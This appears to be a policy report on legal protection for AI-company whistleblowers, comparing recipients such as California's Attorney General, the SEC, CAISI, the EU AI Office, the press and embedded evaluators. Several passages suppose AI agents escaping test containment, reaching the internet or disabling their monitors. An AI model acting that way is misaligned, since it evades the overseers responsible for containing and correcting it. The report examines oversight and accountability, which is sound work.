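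Two other entries on the list of prescribed persons may help. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, has long been prescribed for dangers to the public from work activities. Read literally, that could include an AI laboratory's careless experiments, though the Executive's inspectors have less expertise in language models than in hazards such as unsafe scaffolding. Members of Parliament are also prescribed, for any subject that the list assigns to another body. An engineer who relied on either entry would be fitting her evidence to a recipient responsible for something else, as Haugen's lawyers did with the SEC.

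If she tells the Institute anyway, she can still have protection, but she has to pass the same stricter test as a worker who tells a newspaper. Besides reasonably believing that the information was substantially true and not acting for personal gain, she must show that at least one of these applied:

- she reasonably expected her employer to punish her if she told it or a prescribed person
- no prescribed person covered the subject, and she reasonably expected the employer to conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it
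- she had already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Finally, telling the Institute must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem was, whether it was likely to continue and what the employer had done about any earlier report. If the failure was exceptionally serious, she does not have to meet any of the three conditions in the list, but the rest of the test still applies.

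If an engineer in London warned her manager in March about a dangerous model, heard nothing and wrote to the Institute in May, she would have a good case, because she had raised the matter internally and a government laboratory that handles sensitive information is a much more reasonable choice than a newspaper. But she could not be sure of winning until a tribunal ruled, probably long after she lost her job. If the Institute were on the list, she could have gone there in March without having to meet any of the three conditions or show that her choice was reasonable in all the circumstances.

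### Is the US Center a "federal authority"?

California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a "federal authority", but it does not define the latter term. No court appears to have decided whether the term includes CAISI, so the answer depends on how the statute's wording is read.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, because it is part of a federal agency and the legislators did not write "regulator" or "law enforcement agency", either of which would have excluded it. Courts also tend to read whistleblower laws generously, since the purpose of these laws is to get warnings to people who can use them. But the same sentence of SB 53 also uses "authority" to mean power, in protecting reports to someone with authority over the employee or to a colleague with authority to investigate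 or correct the problem. If the word has the same meaning throughout, a federal authority is a body with power over the matter, and CAISI has none. An employee could answer that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has enforcement powers, for instance over exports.

The broader reading seems somewhat more likely to succeed, but that is little comfort to someone about to risk her career. SB 53 excuses a reasonable mistake about the danger, but it is much less clear that it excuses a mistake about who can receive the disclosure.

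The doubt matters little if the company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of suspected violations to any government agency, and CAISI's staff are federal officials under the exception in trade secret law. The doubt is a serious problem when the danger breaks no law, which is where CAISI's expertise would be most useful. Sending a copy to the Attorney General would protect that copy but not necessarily the one sent to CAISI. A cautious employee would therefore write only to the Attorney General and suggest that his office consult CAISI.

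### The White House accord and the dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies gave private evaluators a larger role after the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its report in late August. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give evaluators "employee-like access", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for AI whistleblowers. About two weeks after Altman's comment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed.

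In one of the accord's four commitments, each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, so a company that broke it might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty, and an employee could not rely on it in court.

Two days after the signing, by Koch's account, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies. OpenAI did not connect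 the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled.

The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page letter, which they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and also published. They denied leaking concerns about the company's ability to monitor its new Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any impropriety in their contact with METR. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Each also gave an individual account.

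| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | What they say happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Technical point of contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, and gave no details. He says that talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI said that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
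| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |

OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

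The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have sent it something he had no permission to share. Or OpenAI could have used a broadly worded policy against people whose outside contacts had become inconvenient. The most useful evidence would be the messages, the instructions Korbak and Balesni received about what they could share, and how OpenAI treated colleagues who shared similar material. OpenAI's silence on these points is only weak evidence against it, because employers often avoid discussing dismissals to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. Wang's case may have a separate explanation, since she says the reason she was given concerned an executive's email, not an evaluator.

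Koch emphasises the timing, arguing that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. This is embarrassing for OpenAI if the researchers' accounts are accurate, but the two-day gap is weak evidence of its motives, because a thorough investigation would almost certainly have begun before Brockman signed the accord.

The dismissals may also affect people who were not involved. The researchers wrote that abrupt terminations were making colleagues afraid to speak, and they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, though the terms were more restrictive than Altman's September pledge had suggested.

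### What the evaluators may see, hear and publish

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce its new arrangement. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish their own risk assessments. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic compared the six METR researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

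OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire were announced on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes separate protocols on discussions with employees, publication and disputes. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. It draws on Сизов, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's statements as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

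| Arrangement | Access | Conversations with employees | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
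| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo may talk to approved staff, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | The published terms set no rule | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

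METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

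In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but fall short of Altman's promise.

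Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because an evaluator that could publish anything it saw might reveal a valuable training method or help criminals bypass a safeguard. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Apollo may explain publicly how any limits affected its conclusions.

For an insider, the rules on conversations matter most. Apollo may not publish information based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for three days. Apollo can look for the gap in the records if they are within its agreed scope. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said, and the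 request may have identified her to her managers. An engineer who is not on the approved list is in a worse position, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before the substance of the conversation begins.

Anthropic's arrangement makes it easier for employees to talk, but much of what METR learns may still remain secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was broader than the categories Anthropic had described in October, perhaps because the study had its own terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

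The redactions soon caused a dispute with Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. White refused on 4 December, conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) argued that a need to keep secrets from competitors did not justify keeping them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. An employee who gives METR important evidence therefore cannot be sure that it will reach a government, or that a legislator who asks for it can get it.

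### What legal protection for these conversations would change

In a hypothetical case, two safety engineers at a Californian developer have the same evidence that a model could escape its test environment and cause a catastrophe. One sends it to the Attorney General, and the other gives it to a METR researcher who works in the same office. The company fires both for sharing it. If the danger meets SB 53's threshold, the engineer who wrote to the Attorney General has a strong retaliation claim.

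An employee in California who is dismissed for what she told METR has no claim under SB 53, because a private evaluator is neither a government body nor her supervisor. The state's general whistleblower statute does not list evaluators either, and a Californian employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason that the law does not forbid. She might argue that her dismissal violated public policy, though that claim is less certain. Her position would be much stronger if she had also told her manager, since SB 53 protects that report.

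OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. In a summary of the policy, OpenAI recognises employees' right to make disclosures to government agencies and gives the SEC and the California Attorney General as examples. METR is not a government agency, even if an employee regularly talks to it for work.

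If the law made evaluators protected recipients, a company in a case like Korbak's could not justify firing someone for a protected report by citing its information policy alone. It would have to prove that it had another sufficient reason. A court would still have to decide which messages reported danger or wrongdoing. When someone exchanges hundreds of messages with an evaluator, most will be about routine matters such as arranging meetings and explaining file formats, which whistleblower law would not normally cover.

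Legislators can protect disclosures to evaluators without protecting every conversation with an outside researcher. British law already treats a disclosure to an outsider as one made to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. An engineer in Anthropic's London office could therefore argue that the company's encouragement to share information with METR is such a procedure, though a tribunal might want something more formal. The EU's whistleblower directive also lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. An AI developer could appoint an evaluator, which would give European employees a recipient who understands their evidence and make it much easier to show that the law protects them.

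### Should a government institute receive reports?

An official recipient at a government institute would not face all the same limits. A company could not redact what an insider told the institute, and the institute's staff could judge the evidence without asking the company to explain it. Insiders might also tell them about problems that their tests cannot find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst risks occur while a company uses a model internally. An institute that receives models shortly before release will miss much of this, but employees may see it happen.

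Expert staff would still have difficulty with some reports. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. An institute could readily confirm that a company had deleted a test result, but might be unable to say whether the result showed a serious danger. We should therefore expect less certainty from any recipient, but this doesn't justify giving the evidence to people who understand it less well.

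The main objection to institutes receiving insider disclosures is that companies would stop cooperating. For example, a developer might lend the UK Institute an unreleased model, and an employee might then report that the developer disabled the model's most dangerous ability before handing it over. The Institute may never receive another model if it confronts the company, but if it does nothing, the employee has taken a risk for no benefit. An institute that depends on voluntary access would be under some pressure to do nothing.

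As long as companies give AI safety institutes access to their models voluntarily, an institute that accepts disclosures from insiders runs a real risk of losing that access. But if an institute can keep its access only by ignoring evidence that a company deceived it, its test results are less reliable than they seem. A company that withdrew access because its employees could lawfully report to the institute would also attract suspicion. The better remedy is for legislatures to make access compulsory for the most capable models, so that an institute does not have to choose between testing models and hearing from insiders.

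An institute's research can also conflict with investigating disclosures. Its scientists may run joint experiments with a company's staff, write papers with them and later work for them. A tip could be about a former colleague, or could influence a test that was supposed to be impartial. The institute would need a separate intake team, with rules on conflicts of interest and on which scientists may see a report. This would cost money and make the institute slightly more formal, but many regulators already separate the staff who receive complaints from those who work with industry every day.

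Political control is a harder problem. Both institutes belong to departments that also want AI companies to invest and grow. Ministers can change an institute's priorities without passing a law, as the British government did in 2025 when it renamed the Institute and announced that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American Center is described as a contact point for industry, which would not reassure an employee who wants to accuse one of the companies, and neither would a reporting channel that the next administration could close. A statute could guarantee confidentiality and restrict who in the department may read a report, but it could not make the institute fully independent of the government that funds it.

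An institute could instead advise a recipient that has legal authority. The regulator would receive the report, remove anything that identified the insider, and send the institute a technical question, such as whether a log shows that a model disabled its monitor. The regulator would remain responsible for the insider and for any enforcement. Expert organisations already do some of this work. According to its website, METR provides technical assistance to the EU AI Office, works with the UK Institute and belongs to a California cybersecurity task force. METR is funded by donations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, so a regulator should consider that relationship before asking METR about one of those companies.

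This arrangement suits the United States better for now, because California's Attorney General is already a protected recipient and CAISI may not be. But each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will recognise the source, and removing identifying details may also remove what an expert needs to interpret the log. The insider should be able to refuse the consultation.

Britain has no AI regulator for the Institute to advise, so the case for making the Institute a prescribed person is stronger. Ministers could do this by order, without a new Act. The Institute would gain no power to compel companies to do anything, but an engineer could report a dangerous model to the government's own experts without first having to work out whether a tribunal would consider the disclosure reasonable.

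## The same disclosure taken to each recipient

On Monday 15 June 2026, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco reads the network logs from a hacking test and finds that the AI agents have reached the public internet four times in two weeks. She tells her manager, who says the team already knows, and the test continues. The company promised in its published safety framework to run such tests without internet access. Nobody has been hurt, and the company plans to sell the model in the United States and Europe in September.

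This section uses a hypothetical engineer to compare real options for disclosure. She is employed under a Californian contract and her job includes keeping tests contained, so she is probably a covered employee under SB 53. Her company is not publicly traded. It is a large frontier developer, so SB 53 requires it to follow its published framework. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition of a large frontier developer, though others probably have since.

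She would have been in a much weaker position a year earlier. In mid-2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* warned that employees who reported a breach of their company's own safety policy had no protection unless the company granted it. SB 53 has since made that kind of breach illegal.

### Seven recipients in June

California's Attorney General is the natural place to start. The engineer can report the broken promise and the danger, she has a strong claim if the company fires her for reporting them, and his office can demand documents and sue. But no rule requires his staff to keep her name secret or reply to her. They may also need help to read the logs, but they can see without it that the logs record internet access, which the framework rules out.

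Because the company has probably broken a law, California's general whistleblower statute also protects her if she reports the breach to another government agency. At the SEC, she would also have to argue that the broken promise misled investors. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, described nearly the same situation in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In his example, a company tells investors that its safety policy makes it the safest one to back, then does not follow the policy. The SEC has had a unit for cyber and emerging technologies since February 2025, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise. The agency could punish the company for misleading investors but could not make it disconnect the test.

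Researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could probably work out quickly whether the agents had found a way out or someone had left a connection open. But CAISI has no procedure for handling her report and no power to demand the rest of the logs.

A congressional committee can hear any disclosure, but the employee's protection depends on what the committee is doing at the time. The general statute covers information that an employee gives to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Testifying about the breach at a hearing is therefore safer than calling a senator's office before anyone has opened an inquiry. SB 53 may not cover that call, since members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority".

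The EU AI Office could read the logs and has promised to reply to insiders, but in June it cannot yet enforce the rules on models, and it can never protect a Californian employee. She still has a reason to report in June, because the Office would then have seven weeks to question her and prepare its demands for August. Reporting abroad is also not unusual. According to AIWI, about 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

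A journalist might reply the same day. But no California statute explicitly protects a disclosure to the public, even if the danger is imminent, and the company could sue the insider over confidential documents. The journalist can promise not to name her but cannot stop the company from trying to identify her. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a February 2026 disclosure about OpenAI's security team. The team had reportedly given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify which employees had seen leaked information.

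A private evaluator would understand the logs, but she would have no clear legal protection for telling one, and the evaluator may have no right to tell anyone else. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators take serious findings to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. It concedes that the steps outside the company will be hard to arrange while companies admit evaluators voluntarily.

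| Recipient | Can she report this? | Is her job protected? | Will they keep her name secret? | Can they judge the logs? | What can they do? | Must they reply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC | Yes, if it misled investors | Yes, if she files before the company retaliates | Yes, and she can file anonymously through a lawyer | Only in part | Demand records and seek fines, but not control the test | No |
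| Congressional committee | Yes | Partly; best during a formal inquiry | No guarantee | Rarely | Demand records and testimony, and publicise them | No |
| Press | Yes | No | The journalist can promise it | Varies | Publish | No, but often quick |
| EU AI Office, June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, by its own policy | Yes | Nothing binding until August | Yes, by its own policy |
| EU AI Office, August 2026 | Yes | Not in California; probably under an EU contract | Yes, by its own policy | Yes | Demand documents, test the model and restrict its sale, though its power over internal tests is disputed | Yes, by its own policy |
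| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes | No clear duty, but she can leave out her name | Partly; expertise is growing | Demand records and sue | No |
| CAISI | No procedure, but she can write | Probably for the breach; unclear for the danger alone | No promise | Yes | Ask the company to cooperate | No |
| Private evaluator | Depends on its agreement with the company | Not clearly | It may have to involve the company | Yes | Ask the company, and publish what the agreement allows | No |

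Based on these answers, the Attorney General is the best first choice in June for a Californian who wants to keep her job, though the AI Office is better at reading the evidence and replying to her.

### August, Dublin and the contractor

From 2 August, the AI Office can demand the logs if it already has the San Francisco engineer's report, but her own risk stays the same. The Office's position would be stronger if she had mentioned the September release, because the research exemption is in dispute.

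The date of her report matters much more if she works in Dublin under an Irish contract. In June, the EU's whistleblower directive protects her only if her report also concerns a subject the directive already covers, which it might if the agents had accessed somebody's personal data. If she reported in June and the agents are still getting out, she should send a new report in August so that her protection does not depend entirely on the law as it stood in June. The Attorney General is a poor choice for her because SB 53 covers only employees whose contracts fall under Californian law.

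A contractor in San Francisco who saw the same logs would lose most of the protection in the table, because both Californian statutes cover only employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote before SB 53 passed, acknowledged that wider coverage could improve accountability but warned of higher costs, since developers might need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks for contractors and third parties. The contractor could still send the SEC an anonymous tip through a lawyer or use the AI Office's inbox, but she would be relying more on secrecy than on legal protection.

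Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had a similar experience. In late 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, as an outside volunteer. He found the safety measures easy to defeat, asked friends in AI safety for advice and took his concerns to OpenAI's board. The company then removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. He was also helping METR with its own tests, and he recalls OpenAI making what he took as a threat to METR's access. An employment statute would not have helped him, because he stood to lose access rather than a job.

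In the last variation, the engineer is an employee in San Francisco again, but the framework does not mention internet access and the company has broken no other rule. The general statute and the argument about misled investors no longer apply. As a covered employee, she could still warn the Attorney General if she reasonably believed that the agents might cause a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. A colleague in marketing with the same fear would have no protection. An engineer in Dublin would lose less protection, because ignoring such a danger can breach the AI Act.

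### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

The Attorney General looks like a good recipient mainly because he has authority over the company, but the SEC had clear authority over Bernard Madoff and failed to stop him. Madoff told clients he was trading shares and options for them while he was paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, examined the agency's failure in a 450-page report in September 2009.

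The SEC received six "substantive" complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. The agency conducted five probes, and two press articles in 2001 also raised doubts about him. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, concluded that the agency "never took the necessary, but basic, steps" to find out whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, according to ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says*.

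Some of the SEC staff were inexperienced, and some did not understand options, which were central to the strategy Madoff claimed to use. The staff accepted confusing and inconsistent answers from him. At one point two SEC teams were investigating Madoff without knowing about each other. According to The Washington Times (2009), they found out when he told one team that he had already given the information to the other.

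Better training in options would have helped enforcement staff, but it was not essential. *SEC Inspector General Finds Madoff Enforcement Failures* (2009), on Jim Hamilton's blog, explains that perhaps the most egregious failure, in the Inspector General's view, was that staff never checked Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party. Other firms would have had records of any real trades, and even staff who barely understood the strategy could have asked for them.

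The engineer can make a similar check easier. If a company rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider may also have a record of what the company's agents connected to. If she tells the Attorney General which provider has the traffic logs, his staff can compare them with the company's account. She can also ask his staff to find out what the company has told the Office of Emergency Services, so that the two state offices do not look at the same test while unaware of each other's work, as happened with the SEC's teams.

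Madoff's case is an imperfect guide because it concerns one agency before Congress created its whistleblower programme, and because the best-known complainant, Harry Markopolos, was an outsider. A Madoff employee with the real account records would have been much harder to dismiss. But the case does show that a regulator with jurisdiction, investigators and repeated warnings can still fail to ask the most important question.

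### Whom AI insiders trust

AIWI began surveying people at leading AI companies in 2025, and Koch described the early results on The Cognitive Revolution. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern or act on it. About half had low confidence in their ability to judge whether something was dangerous. Over 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about the internal whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.

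Respondents strongly supported having a single dedicated place to report. One said they would not contact the government unless they knew the right person or agency. Some thought their only option in a serious case was to go straight to a journalist.

These numbers are less reliable than they seem. Koch did not say how many people had responded, so "100%" could mean ten people or a hundred. AIWI distributed the survey through its own network and then through a public call, and people who distrust the authorities may have been more willing to answer. AIWI was also campaigning for a dedicated channel at the AI Office when it asked about one. The early results came before the Office opened its tool and before SB 53 took effect, so we cannot tell from them whether insiders trust either.

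A follow-up survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University was recruiting respondents in mid-2026. It includes AIWI's checks for impostors, such as questions that only company insiders should be able to answer. These checks should make the answers more reliable, though they won't make the respondents typical. The results do not appear to be public yet.

People fear speaking up well before they consider going to a regulator. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* expected that using official channels inside the company would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a separate study, which found that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear for their reputations. The figure may not apply to staff at frontier developers,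 because "AI workers" is a much broader group.

People who do speak up often begin inside the company anyway. The same AIWI page cites the SEC's 2021 report, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the problem internally. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* draws on a journalist's extensive work with whistleblowers, almost all of whom had tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. Half of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied went outside first, but by the time many insiders consider a regulator, their managers already know they are worried.

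An official recipient therefore has to persuade people to report to it. Beri and Baker note that earlier whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. They recommend public endorsements, compulsory training and advice for people who are unsure what they have seen. The advice may be especially valuable to AI insiders if half of them doubt their own judgement.

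### Going public or reporting in confidence

Insiders still go to the press even though official recipients now exist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios in November 2026 about the growing gap between AI's power and human control. An insider may believe a model is too dangerous to release without being able to point to a broken rule, which could be one reason these sources went to a journalist.

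The press is also fast, and publicity can prompt several authorities to act at once. In August 2025 journalists revealed a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation, according to AIWI's collection of cases. An insider who had sent the document to one regulator in confidence might have waited months for a similar response.

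AIWI found 16 anonymous disclosures about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, and all of them went through journalists. AIWI built its collection from public sources, so a confidential report to the SEC or the AI Office would not have appeared in it. The collection therefore cannot show whether insiders prefer the press to regulators, or which kind of recipient achieves more.

Publicity does not always prompt a passive agency to act. The 2001 articles about Madoff did not lead the SEC to uncover his fraud, and the strongest political pressure came after he had confessed. In 2009, Senator Chuck Grassley, who later sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, blamed "a culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite." Meta's document was much harder to ignore because it came from inside the company and Meta's lawyers had approved it.

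The case for confidential reporting is stronger when the evidence is dangerous. The engineer's logs may reveal a previously unknown flaw that let the agents out and that a criminal could also use. A regulator needs the details of the flaw to judge whether the company has fixed it, but newspaper readers don't. The logs could also contain trade secrets, which are safer to give to an official than to a reporter.

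A public account can also be too vague to act on. Koch said on the podcast that one leading AI company had no working monitoring for three to four weeks after a major release. He did not name the company, perhaps to protect his source. Listeners learned something worrying about the industry, but no regulator could have opened a case based on it. In a confidential report, the same source could have given the company's name, the dates and the title of the incident file.

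The engineer should go to the Attorney General before the press, because he can demand the logs and she can keep her protection. That would change if an attack looked likely within days and his office did not respond. A newspaper might then be the only recipient able to get the test stopped in time, and the public interest in a warning could outweigh the risk to her career. She could still withhold the technical details that would help an attacker.

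If the Attorney General is silent for several weeks, the engineer could go to a legislator before going to the press. The legislator can ask the Attorney General's office what it is doing about tests with internet access, without publishing the engineer's evidence or even seeing the logs. This puts less pressure on the office than a front-page story, but it also exposes the engineer less.

### Using more than one recipient

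Legal protection for disclosing evidence to one recipient does not extend to disclosing it to another. If the engineer sends a file to the Attorney General and then to a newspaper, SB 53 protects only the first disclosure. The company could fire her and argue that it would have done so for the leak alone, and her going to the newspaper would make that defence much easier.

The order also matters at the SEC. She has to file before the company retaliates, and Koch warned, from memory, that the SEC may refuse an award if the information is already public. The law makes an exception for whistleblowers who were the source of a news report, but to use it she would have to prove that she was the leaker.

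Going to another American authority before the SEC is less of a problem. If an insider tells the Attorney General or Congress and sends the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC's rules let her keep the earlier date when it considers an award. The earlier date does not apply to her protection against retaliation. Reporting to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit SEC protection, according to AIWI, but it does not replace a report to the SEC.

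Telling a manager first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, and California protects an internal report of a suspected breach. But it also makes a later anonymous report easier to trace. The engineer has already spoken to her manager, so if investigators ask about the agents a month later, he will probably guess that she contacted them. This makes anonymity less useful to her and a written record more useful.

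Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A dated report to a protected recipient would establish what she had reported and when, and could give her a statute to sue under, though it would not settle why the company fired her.

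Even a successful legal claim may not restore a whistleblower's career. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, and AIWI says his reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases after the company retaliated, but received only about £10,000 in compensation and was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

The engineer should speak to a lawyer before she sends anything else. If she is unsure whether the logs are alarming, she can ask independent experts anonymously through AIWI's Third Opinion service, without naming her employer or having to share confidential information. She could then write to the Attorney General and repeat her concern to her manager on the same day. If the lawyer thinks investors were misled, she should also report to the SEC that day.

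She could go to the AI Office next without sending it the logs. She could point to the promise in the public framework and suggest that the Office ask for every record of internet access during hacking tests. This would carry less legal risk than sending the confidential logs, and from 2 August the Office could demand them.
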